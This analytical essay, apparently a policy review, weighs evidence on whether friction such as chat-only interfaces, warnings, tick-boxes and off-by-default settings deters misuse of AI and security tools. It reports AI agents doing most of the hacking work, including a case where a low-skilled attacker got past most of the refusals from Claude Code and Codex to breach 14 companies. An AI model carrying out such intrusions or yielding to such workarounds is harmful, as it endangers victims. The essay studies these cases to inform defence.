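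In the 2,299 messages that people sent to the assistant, experienced competitors described problems in technical detail, while novices tended to write vague requests. Some novices asked again and again in the hope of a better answer. As the day went on, teams handed larger parts of the work to the assistant. Many participants later complained of faulty reasoning and code that did not run. Tang and colleagues suspect that users caused some of these problems, since the agents did not run into them.

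An agent writes its own next instruction after seeing what the last one did, so a beginner's vague prompts matter much less. In the terms of the biology trials, this narrows the elicitation gap. The best of twelve combinations of agent design and model scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 to run. But no novice operated it.

Tang and colleagues also varied the models behind the agents, which RAND did not. All four agent designs did about equally badly with weaker models, but the design mattered a good deal with stronger ones, and the best designs could plan far ahead and use tools freely. The invented table has the same pattern, with the agent adding little to a weak model and a lot to a strong one. The pattern suggests that offering only a chat window prevented little harm in 2024 and could prevent more now, unless chat has improved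 enough to make up the difference.

Success at hacking through the chat window depended partly on skill with AI. Participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A provider that relies on a chat window to hold back novices is therefore relying partly on their inexperience with AI, which diminishes through ordinary use of chatbots.

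Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, a computer science student who had never done any hacking, used an open-source agent framework, which is software that connects a model to existing security tools. They compared her with 29 people who had attempted the challenges of Austria's national competition. She found it easier to get started because the framework gave her an overview and a structure to follow, and she could try many strategies while spending little time on each.

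This case is weak evidence about novices in general. The student is one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience running computer systems. She counts as a novice here because she lacked training in hacking. Installing a framework was probably no great obstacle for her, but it might have been for somebody who has never opened a command line.

### Do weaker teams gain more or less?

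The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training for people and AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the result. It held a three-day competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge, of which 958 were human-only and 120 worked with agents under human supervision. Of the teams with agents, 87 (73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

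IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams, which is accurate for speed. Lower-ranked teams with agents were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. In the top 5 percent, teams with agents solved challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams.

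The weaker teams gained more in the share of challenges solved. Teams with agents had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams across the whole field, but 2.3 times in the top 10 percent and 1.69 times in the top 5 percent. The solve rate is the more worrying figure for misuse, because an attacker who could not break in at all before will probably not mind taking an extra hour.

The slower times may not mean that agents slowed anyone down, because Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge. If agents helped some weak teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, those late finishes would lower the average speed of teams with agents, even though no team did worse than it would have alone. Accounts of the data also differ. Hack The Box says that teams with agents were 43 percent faster across all solving teams, but Help Net Security's *What happens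 when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

The figure of 3.2 also needs careful interpretation. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the success rate of teams with agents by that of human-only teams, then averaged the ratios. If 5 percent of teams with agents and 1 percent of human-only teams solved a challenge, that would count as a fivefold advantage, even though 95 percent of the teams with agents failed. Teams also chose whether to bring agents, and those that did may have been more technically able to begin with. The competition shows that agents did not mainly benefit experts, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how much they helped novices.

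Records from a student competition suggest that people also learn less when AI does more of the work. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) compares results from 2021 to 2026. New entrants now start out stronger than any earlier entrants, but students who returned after AI tools became common improved at nearly half the earlier rate. In a longer white paper of the same name, the academy adds that some competitors used agents in 2026 and calls AI the most plausible main cause of the changes.

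Novices' reliance on agents could make friction more useful. The British car thieves whom Clarke described already had skills to build on when the new locks arrived, whereas someone who has only ever told an agent what to do may have little skill to fall back on if a provider takes the agent away. He can still look for another agent, though, and that takes less effort than learning to hack.

### The accounts that Anthropic caught

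Competitors have permission to attack their targets. The best figures on people who attack without permission come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Eighty percent of the accounts had used Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Risk scores did not differ significantly among accounts that used only the chat window, only the API, or only coding agents.

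Technical skill was also a poor guide to the rest of the score. The researchers removed skill from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in that remaining score. However, investigators had to judge skill from what people did with Claude, and an agent's competent work can make its user look competent too. Such errors would tend to weaken the correlation.

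Over the year, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 to 56 percent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more people of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations, whereas such users had earlier asked mostly for help with preparation.

These figures can't show whether the interface keeps attackers out, because every account in the sample belongs to somebody who got in. Suppose that 700 would-be attackers try to install a coding agent and all of them succeed. Now suppose that 7,000 try and nine out of ten fail at the installation. In both cases 700 attackers end up using the product, and if Anthropic catches them all, its records look the same, even though the interface has stopped 6,300 people in the second case.

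The equal risk scores have a similar weakness. A beginner who made no progress in the chat window may have given up after a few messages, before doing anything that would get them banned. The chat users in the sample are therefore likely to be people for whom chat worked well enough, so it would not be surprising if they resembled the agent users.

Anthropic's way of choosing the accounts adds to the problem. It picked these 832 from the accounts it had banned because it knew enough about their activities to classify them. An agent that carries out a long series of actions leaves more evidence to classify than a short conversation does, which may have inflated the 80 percent figure. The sample also omits careful attackers whom Anthropic never noticed. If they are also the most skilled and the most dangerous, skill and risk are more closely correlated among attackers in general than in this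 sample.

To measure deterrence, a provider would need to count the people who started and gave up, and compare groups that used different interfaces. The 832 accounts do show that Claude Code's interface failed to stop more than 660 of the people who misused it, and that many of them did not need much skill.

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. Its operators used Claude Code, as most of the others did, and asked for about as wide a range of help as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They stood out because they had built their own interface to the model, which let it carry an attack from one stage to the next with little human involvement.

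### One person doing the work of a team

Within a year, other attackers could download software that reproduced much of what the espionage group had built. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes these publicly available attack frameworks. Each is a wrapper that spares the next attacker the part of the job that demanded the most skill. Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone.

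The report describes lone operators who each kept up a campaign against multiple victims: a politically motivated hacker using stolen API keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled people. In one theft from a software company, the attacker collected login data for more than 40 client organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

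Anthropic heads this part of the report "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but some of its cases don't fully support that claim. A lone operator can be an expert, and the report often doesn't make clear whether the agent did the work of an expert's colleagues or supplied skills that a beginner lacked. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common either situation is.

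A case closer to a novice came to light in June 2026, when the research group OALABS analysed more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the attacker typed vague requests and let Claude Code work out the rest. He also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies. Together, the two agents raised only ten policy violations, and he got past most of them.

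The agents did not make up for everything he lacked. He asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name, location and education history, and he left the agents on a server whose owner found them and passed the files to the researchers. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money from what he took, and the agents objected most often when asked to help turn stolen data into cash. Hiding and getting paid may remain hard for a novice even after breaking in has become easy, though researchers are more likely to find attackers who hide badly.

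OALABS doubts that broader refusals would help, because security professionals make the same requests every day and attackers could switch to older or less restrictive models. Anthropic sends some requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme for defenders. Someone running an open-weight model would face neither the refusals nor the verification. Schneier on Security predicts that such models will pass from person to person as hacking scripts once did, and argues that small open models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the leading ones. Attackers do not need models that good. A free model that matched those RAND tested in April 2026 could probably solve the same challenges, if the user could get it running.

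## Warnings, confirmations and declarations of purpose

The easiest friction for an AI provider to add is a prompt that interrupts the user, such as a warning, a second button to confirm a request, or a box for declaring a legitimate purpose. The provider needs no new model for this and doesn't have to know who the user is. But the user can still carry on, so the prompt works only if they notice it, read it, believe it and change course. Most of what researchers know about these four stages comes from web browsers, whose makers have shown security warnings for years and can count how many people click past them.

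### Where a warning loses people

Some warnings go unnoticed because they don't interrupt the user. Browser makers once relied on a small padlock or a coloured address bar to show whether a connection was secure. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at these signs while browsing normally. It also describes an experiment in which researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails with links to fraudulent pages. Of the people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not interrupt them, 90 percent fell for the fraud, compared with 45 percent of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's.

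Users can easily dismiss a warning without reading it, even when it blocks their way. In a 2006 laboratory study, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning, which browsers show when a website fails to prove its identity. Only one participant could later tell the researchers what the warning had said. Akhawe and Felt found similar haste outside the laboratory when they analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users in 2013. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, and nearly half of them decided within 3.5 seconds. Users opened Chrome's further explanation for only 1.6 percent of the warnings.

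People who do read a warning may not believe it, sometimes with good reason. A certificate warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, or merely that the site's owner has set it up badly. Warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (pages that trick people into giving up passwords) are almost always correct. Users of both browsers clicked through certificate warnings far more often than the other two kinds:

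| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox (%) | Clicked through in Chrome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Phishing | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Certificate | 33.0 | 70.2 |

Whether people believe a warning also depends on what they already think of the site. Chrome users ignored between about 11 and 25 percent of malware warnings, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the share rose when a well-known website accidentally carried an advertisement from a malicious address, because people trusted the website more than the warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that browsing history affects whether people heed Chrome's malware warnings.

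An extra step is meant to help at the last stage, changing course. Chrome's designers added a second click to the malware and phishing warnings because they expected it to be a strong deterrent. Yet Firefox users, who needed only one click, bypassed the same kinds of warning less often than Chrome users did. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass, and about 85 percent of the people who reached the last one went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that more clicks rarely change it. They did not design the study to test this, though, and they allow that a harder obstacle might still deter people.

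Earlier laboratory research had made warnings look much weaker. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people as they looked up information online. On a bank's website, 90 percent of participants using Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55 percent of those using Firefox 3, whose warning was more elaborate. On a library's website, where they had less to lose, the figures were 100 and 60 percent. Yet in the researchers' earlier survey of 409 other people, fewer than half said they would continue past such warnings.

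A replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt summarise, did not find the same advantage for Firefox. Eighty percent of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 3.5 and 72 percent did so in Internet Explorer 7. When the researchers asked why, 46 percent said they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate how often people ignore warnings in daily life. They may also exaggerate or hide differences between designs.

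The field data have a different weakness, because click-through rates depend partly on how often a browser repeats a warning. An AI provider that counted clicks would have the same problem. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a certificate, but Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Suppose a woman turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Chrome she sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90 percent. In Firefox the same behavior produces two warnings and one click-through, a rate of 50 percent. Chrome also allowed no way past the warning on important sites such as PayPal, and so recorded no decision there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 certificate warnings, shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

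Warnings may be least effective at deterring technically skilled people. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so lower risk does not explain the difference. However, Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did, and using Linux is only a rough sign of skill. If the tendency holds for chatbots, warnings will have the least effect on the users most able to make use of the answer.

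### Warnings people have seen before

A warning that works at first may fail later because of habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning they have seen often. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. People habituated much less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

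A single session in a scanner does not represent working life well, so a later study, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), extended the test to five days. It found that habituation persisted across the week and that warnings with changing designs kept their advantage throughout. The same group ran both studies, so the second is a useful extension of the first but not an independent check. Brain scans and eye movements also measure attention rather than compliance, and a person who only glances at a familiar warning may still heed it.

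In Akhawe and Felt's browser data, Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 81.8 percent of the time, and half of those clicks came within about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the rarer warning about an expired certificate 57.4 percent of the time and took about a second longer. Frequent exposure to the common error is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the errors also differ in meaning. An expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work normally, so the warning may surprise people more.

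Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. Chatbot users already dismiss cookie banners, update notices and reminders that the model can make mistakes, so they may have learned to ignore messages like a misuse warning before a provider first shows them one. Every extra prompt also uses up some of people's limited patience for security tasks.

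Varying a warning's design would solve only part of the misuse problem, because it helps people notice the warning but doesn't stop a fraudster who notices it from clicking "continue".

### Making people think and making them stop

Browser warnings protect the person who sees them. Someone who learns that a page may infect his computer has a new, selfish reason to leave. A fraudster who sees a warning against fraud learns nothing new and would lose money by stopping. The warning might still affect him by making him feel watched or by taking away the excuse that he didn't know the rules. Clarke's situational crime prevention includes both effects, but they have little to do with whether people understand a certificate error.

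Chatbot researchers, too, often use "friction" to mean a pause for thought, and even "misuse" can mean a well-meaning user's mistake. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that they want to "dampen misuse", by which they mean relying on a model too much. In their experiment, 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, and could press a button to see which answer a language model would choose.

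Before the main task, each participant took a short quiz. If a person in the friction group outscored the model in a subject, pressing the button for that subject brought up a second button with a reminder of both scores. Participants who got this extra step asked for the model's answer significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The paper gives the size of the friction group as both 47 and 53, but 47 cannot be right because 49 people in the group got the extra step in mathematics.

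The extra step had a side effect. Nobody had outscored the model in biology, so nobody received the second button there, but people in the friction group still asked for help with biology less often than the others. Collins and colleagues suggest that participants had become more confident in themselves or had concluded that the model was poor in general. An AI provider that added such a step for a few dangerous subjects might likewise discourage honest users from asking about related ones.

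It is also unclear how much the click itself mattered. The second button came with a message telling the participant that he was better at the subject than the model, which is a good reason to do without help. Given the browser results, the message may explain most of the effect. A motivated novice who needs the model to write code would not get that message, because he is worse than the model at that task.

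Chen and Gero tested much heavier obstacles in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (August 2026). Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, without AI, and with six versions of the chatbot that each added a different friction to every exchange. One version required prompts of at least 20 words. Another made users draft their own answer before they could see the model's. A third made them hold down four keys to read the response, and a fourth hid the response after 15 seconds. The fifth limited the model to a single sentence, and the sixth limited it to asking questions.

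All six versions increased workload and the time people needed. An average paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the slowest version, which set a minimum prompt length. All six were also slower on average than writing without AI. But participants felt that the text was more their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it. The version that only asked questions improved memory most clearly.

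It is hard to tell from these results whether friction would stop people, because participants had agreed to write the paragraphs and received a $30 gift card, so they were not free to lose interest as ordinary users are. Chen and Gero also say that they did not want to discourage chatbot use, and they dropped designs with long waits partly because these seemed punitive. They wanted users to put effort into the writing, whereas a provider trying to deter a fraudster would be content to waste the fraudster's effort.

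Some honest participants resisted anyway. Two found ways to meet the minimum prompt length without thinking more, despite Chen and Gero's check against padding. One participant complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and another described writing things for the sake of it. A box that requires users to state the purpose of a request would probably produce similar behaviour, and the provider could enforce a minimum length but could not ensure that the statement was true.

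### Ticking a box to clone a voice

Voice cloning is a direct test of such declarations. The software imitates a real person's speech from a recording, and scammers have used it to impersonate relatives in distress. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a 2025 assessment by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

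IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that testers cloned a colleague's voice from existing audio using ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They only had to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to confirm that they had the legal right to clone the voice. In a separate test of a wider set of tools, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found that many required only an account, a recording and a ticked box.

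The other two companies in the Consumer Reports test required some speech. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the testers easily bypassed this. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement. NBC Miami describes this as "somewhat effective", while IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass as well. Anyone Descript turned away could have gone to one of the four companies that only required users to tick a box.

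A spoken statement should still be more selective than a tick box. A podcaster who wants to clone her own voice can read two sentences aloud in less than a minute, while a scammer has to obtain or fake the same words in his victim's voice. The German helmet law is selective in a similar way, whereas ticking a box takes everyone the same second. Requiring a spoken statement does create difficulties for some honest users, such as a family with the right to recreate the voice of someone who has died.

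Consumer Reports measured whether a tester who intended to get past the box could do so, not how many ordinary users hesitated, so the box may still stop some people. Someone who impulsively decides to mimic a colleague as a joke might think again when he has to declare that she agreed. If he ticks the box anyway, his false statement is on record and could matter in a later dispute. But a company that relies on the box needs evidence that some people turn back, and these tests provide none.

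There is little evidence about what the companies have changed since. In an undated complaint against Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America says users must read a script as well as make the declaration of rights. Speechify may have added the script after the Consumer Reports test, which recorded only the declaration. The federation says the script is easy to circumvent and the declaration offers no meaningful protection. Nobody appears to have repeated the six-company test, so it's unclear whether the other companies have replaced checkboxes with spoken consent.

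### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

The best evidence that a warning can change the behaviour of people with harmful intentions comes from the pornography website Pornhub. From March 2022 it showed a warning message and a pop-up chatbot, called reThink, to people in the United Kingdom whose searches suggested they were looking for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation* reports that a search triggered both if it contained any of more than 28,000 banned terms. The chatbot told users that their behaviour was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service that helps people stop.

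WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports that the trial displayed 4,400,960 warnings, about half of them accompanied by the chatbot. Searches for abuse material on the site fell during the trial, and most sessions that triggered the warning did not appear to include another such search. These results count against the view that warnings affect only well-meaning people, because many users apparently stopped even though they had typed the search themselves and the message offered them no protection from a virus or a fraudster.

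Far fewer people accepted help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information or services, about one for every 1,700 appearances. People clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times. According to the slides *reThink Chatbot*, the helpline identified 46 people who had used the chatbot, and they made at least 68 contacts between them. The low rate does not make the chatbot worthless, since some of these people may have changed their lives. But it suggests that if the pop-ups reduced searches, they did so mainly by discouraging people on the spot rather than by getting them into treatment.

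The counts are uncertain. The slides give 2.77 million chatbot sessions from the Internet Watch Foundation's records but 2.2 million from the records of Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub. The lower number fits WIRED's statement that the chatbot appeared in half the cases. Both numbers count sessions rather than people, so one person could be counted many times.

A larger difficulty is that the trial had no comparison group, because every search with a banned term was supposed to trigger the warning. The evaluators had daily search totals from July 2021, eight months before the chatbot arrived, so they could compare the periods before and after. But searches might have fallen for other reasons, such as publicity or changes in who visited the site. The true fall may also have been steeper than the totals showed, because Aylo kept adding to the list of banned terms, which would tend to raise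 the count.

Users may also have had several reasons for not searching again. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 sessions trigger the warning, 40 of them by accident through an ambiguous word. All 40 of those users move on to something else. Of the 60 who wanted abuse material, 30 stop and 30 try again. The site would record that 70 percent did not repeat the search, although only half of those seeking abuse material had stopped. Some of the 30 who stopped might also have gone to another website, where Pornhub could not count them. If a banned search returned no results, as seems likely, others may have given up because there was nothing to see, rather than because of the message.

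The trial therefore provides fairly strong evidence about searches on one site, but much weaker evidence about how much abuse material people went on to view. A randomised trial could separate the effect of the warning from that of the block by showing a plain "no results" page for some blocked searches and the same page with a warning for others. It would still miss people who moved to other sites unless researchers could follow them, which would be difficult to do ethically.

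The reThink warning also differed from a tick-box in that only certain searches triggered it. Between 0.13 and 0.17 percent of sessions contained such a search, so most visitors had no chance to become habituated to the warning. Anyone who did see it had reason to think that the site had noticed what they typed. A voice-cloning company that shows every customer the same box does not give that impression.

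An AI provider could copy this approach only where it can recognise harmful requests as reliably as Pornhub's list of terms could. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to search for child abuse material on a pornography site, but many people have good reasons to ask for help finding a security hole in a website. If one such request in a hundred came from a criminal, 99 of every 100 warnings would go to honest users. They would see the warning most often and soon stop noticing it, while the criminal might be seeing it for the first time.

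## Leaving out the easy interface

A provider that doubts the value of warnings can instead leave out the easy way to use a capability. The capability still exists, but only people who can write code, use an API, get through a difficult installation or find a switched-off setting will reach it. Users have no message to get used to, and the provider doesn't have to build an interface. Unlike a warning, which users can dismiss with a click, this obstacle takes skill to get past.

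### What a novice must supply

How much skill omission demands depends on what developers have already made public:

| What is public | What a novice must still supply |
|---|---|
| A paper describing the method | Working code, training data, computing power, and the judgement to tell whether the result is any good |
| The code | Training data, computing power, an installation that runs, and repairs when it doesn't |
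| A trained model to download | Suitable hardware, an installation that runs, and sensible settings |
| An API | An account, a means of payment, and a short program |
| A feature that is off by default | Knowledge that the feature exists and where to switch it on |
| A website or a chat bot | The request |

Only one person has to write a wrapper to move all its users to the last row. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people could write a wrapper for some harmful use, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of writing and publishing one in a given year. The chance that none of them does so that year is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, which is less than 1 percent. On average, they would publish five wrappers a year, and the first would appear after about ten weeks. Leaving out the easy interface can therefore fail even when nearly everyone with the necessary skill has moral objections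 to writing a wrapper or would rather do something else.

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of supplying two of the missing pieces. They gave 39 people two hours to make a video in which a member of the research team appeared to speak a harmless sentence. The participants had taken at least an introductory course in computing or visual effects, but had no particular expertise in deepfakes. Using whatever tools they could find, nine of them (23 percent) produced a complete fake. The researchers then invited everyone back, told them which tools to use and gave them tutorials, and 17 of 29 (59 percent) succeeded.

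Some of that improvement must come from practice, since the participants had tried the same task before. Ten people skipped the second session, and they may have been the ones who found the first most discouraging. Even if all ten had returned and failed again, the success rate would have been 17 of 39, or 44 percent, nearly double the original rate. The fakes were poor, though, and human reviewers recognised every one.

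Mehta and colleagues name finding the right tool as the main obstacle, followed by getting it to run. But half of participants' requests for help during the first session concerned debugging and only about one in seven concerned the choice of tool, which suggests the opposite order. However, someone who has chosen the wrong tool may not know it, and so may not ask for help. Forty percent of participants lost motivation during the session, for reasons including long debugging and a lack of coding knowledge.

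### From face-swapping code to chat bots

Sexual image forgery has moved down most of the rows in the table within a decade. Since 2017, people have used face-swapping software to make sexual images of women without their consent. Developers shared the code openly on GitHub, a site for publishing software. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes one such project's notice that the software was not for inappropriate, illicit or unethical purposes. Like the tick-boxes on voice-cloning sites, the notice could not stop anyone who ignored it.

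A more serious obstacle was that the code was hard to use. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes how people had to search forums for model files and programs, or pay a forum member to do the work. The researchers believe that this kept most people out. Members of one forum charged an average of $87.50 for a video, while "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, charged an average of $0.64 for an image. The researchers treat this gap as a collapse in barriers, but the price of the same product has probably fallen by less, because the comparison is between a commissioned video and a still image.

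In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of these wrapper websites in July 2024 and found that customers needed neither technical nor photo-editing skills. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. Four never required customers to log in, even to buy credits. The researchers write that the sites have "erased the friction that once may have stopped the initial casual curiosity". That would matter most for impulsive misusers, who would not have taken the time to install software.

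Even running such a site no longer takes much skill. Five of the 20 sites offered API access to their highest-paying customers, and Gibson and colleagues report that several sold a version that buyers could run under their own brand and at their own prices. One technical team can therefore supply many sellers, so closing individual sites does less to reduce supply.

The newest count comes from *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank. It covers 181 websites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in one month. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two counts cover different sites, and a person who visits several sites is probably counted once for each. Some visitors also leave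 without making an image. Most sites offer one to five free images and then charge about $0.10 to $0.50 each, although ISD elsewhere gives $1 as the low end.

Bots inside messaging apps let customers make images without leaving the chat. Many of these bots take payment in the app's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so customers don't have to trust the bot's operator with a card number. General-purpose products can also end up providing an easy interface, as xAI's chatbot Grok did on the social network X.

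Other people make the images on their own computers, using variants of open-weight image models that somebody has adjusted to reproduce one real person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 such variants on public sites, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the about 2,000 it examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

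Nearly all of those downloads were of variants posted by 2,804 uploaders, an average of about 5,300 downloads each. One uploader had posted 975 variants, while about half had posted just one. The download figures overstate the number of abusers, because one person can download many files and most variants carried no sexual label. But the hosting sites' rules against sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to leave such labels off.

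Some customers still rely on another person's skill. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large freelance marketplace, including a service that trains custom models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies part of an anonymous forum where people ask one another for fake nudes, even though websites will make them for less than a dollar. Price and difficulty may not explain these requests, since ISD found that people often posted such images to humiliate the woman in front of an audience.

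The easier interface cannot explain all of this growth, because the underlying models improved in the same years. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of new variants jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model came out. As with hacking agents, the two changes probably reinforced each other, since a forgery reaches few people unless it is convincing and anybody can make it quickly.

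A wrapper has a weakness that bare code lacks because its operator needs customers to find it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to nudify apps within the first 20 results, so search engines were removing the obstacle that Mehta and colleagues ranked first. Operators also need hosting, and Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a review of 85 sites, found that they still benefited from mainstream infrastructure companies. Intermediaries can restore some friction. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer found them. It is unknown whether the apps' users gave up or moved to websites.

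### The day Office stopped trusting macros

Microsoft's decision to block macros by default in its Office programs is close to a natural experiment on off-by-default settings. Macros are small programs inside documents. Companies use them to automate spreadsheets, and criminals used them to infect computers by emailing a document and persuading the recipient to let its macro run. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for the main kind in files from the internet. People who needed macros could still allow them with more effort, but an attacker now had to persuade the victim to make that effort.

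The security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that the use of macros in the criminal email campaigns it tracks fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. According to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, Proofpoint considered this one of the largest recent shifts in email attacks.

Most of the fall Proofpoint reported came before most customers had the new block. According to The Stack's *One of the largest email threat landscape shifts in recent history*, a preview version of Office began blocking the main kind of macro in April 2022, but the standard version did so only on 27 July. Microsoft had also briefly reversed the change that month, as Wixey notes in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*. HKCERT's *As Microsoft blocks Office macros hackers find new attack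 vectors* attributes attackers' early shift to Microsoft's announcement. Attackers who knew about the change had months to try other methods while the old one still worked, and a provider that gives long notice before it removes a feature may give misusers the same opportunity.

After Microsoft blocked macros by default, attackers moved to container files, which bundle other files together, and to Windows shortcut files. Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using container files rose from about 70 in October 2021 to nearly 200 in June 2022. At least ten groups started using shortcut files after February 2022 (Paganini, 2022, *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default*).

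These figures show that displacement happened but not how complete it was. Container campaigns rose by about 130 between the two dates. If attackers ran 600 macro campaigns at the start, a 66 percent fall would have removed about 400, and container files would have replaced a third of them. If they ran only 200, the fall would have removed about 130, and container files would have replaced them all. A campaign can also use more than one kind of file, so adding up the categories may count some attacks twice. There is also no comparison group to show what attackers would have done without the announcement.

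Displaced attacks might also have worked less well. A security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Circumvent Microsoft Efforts to Block Macros* (2022) points out that the new routes show victims more consent prompts. The browser studies give some reason to doubt that the extra prompts helped, since people who had clicked through one warning usually clicked through the next. The number of infected computers would be a better measure, but campaign counts do not provide it.

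The macro block is strong evidence that a default can make one method unattractive within months, even to people who earn their living from it. It is weaker evidence about novices, because Proofpoint's figures do not separate them from professional criminals. Professionals knew several ways to deliver harmful software and could experiment with others, while a beginner who had only a ready-made macro kit would have had to wait for someone to make another kit.

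### Can an agent write the missing software?

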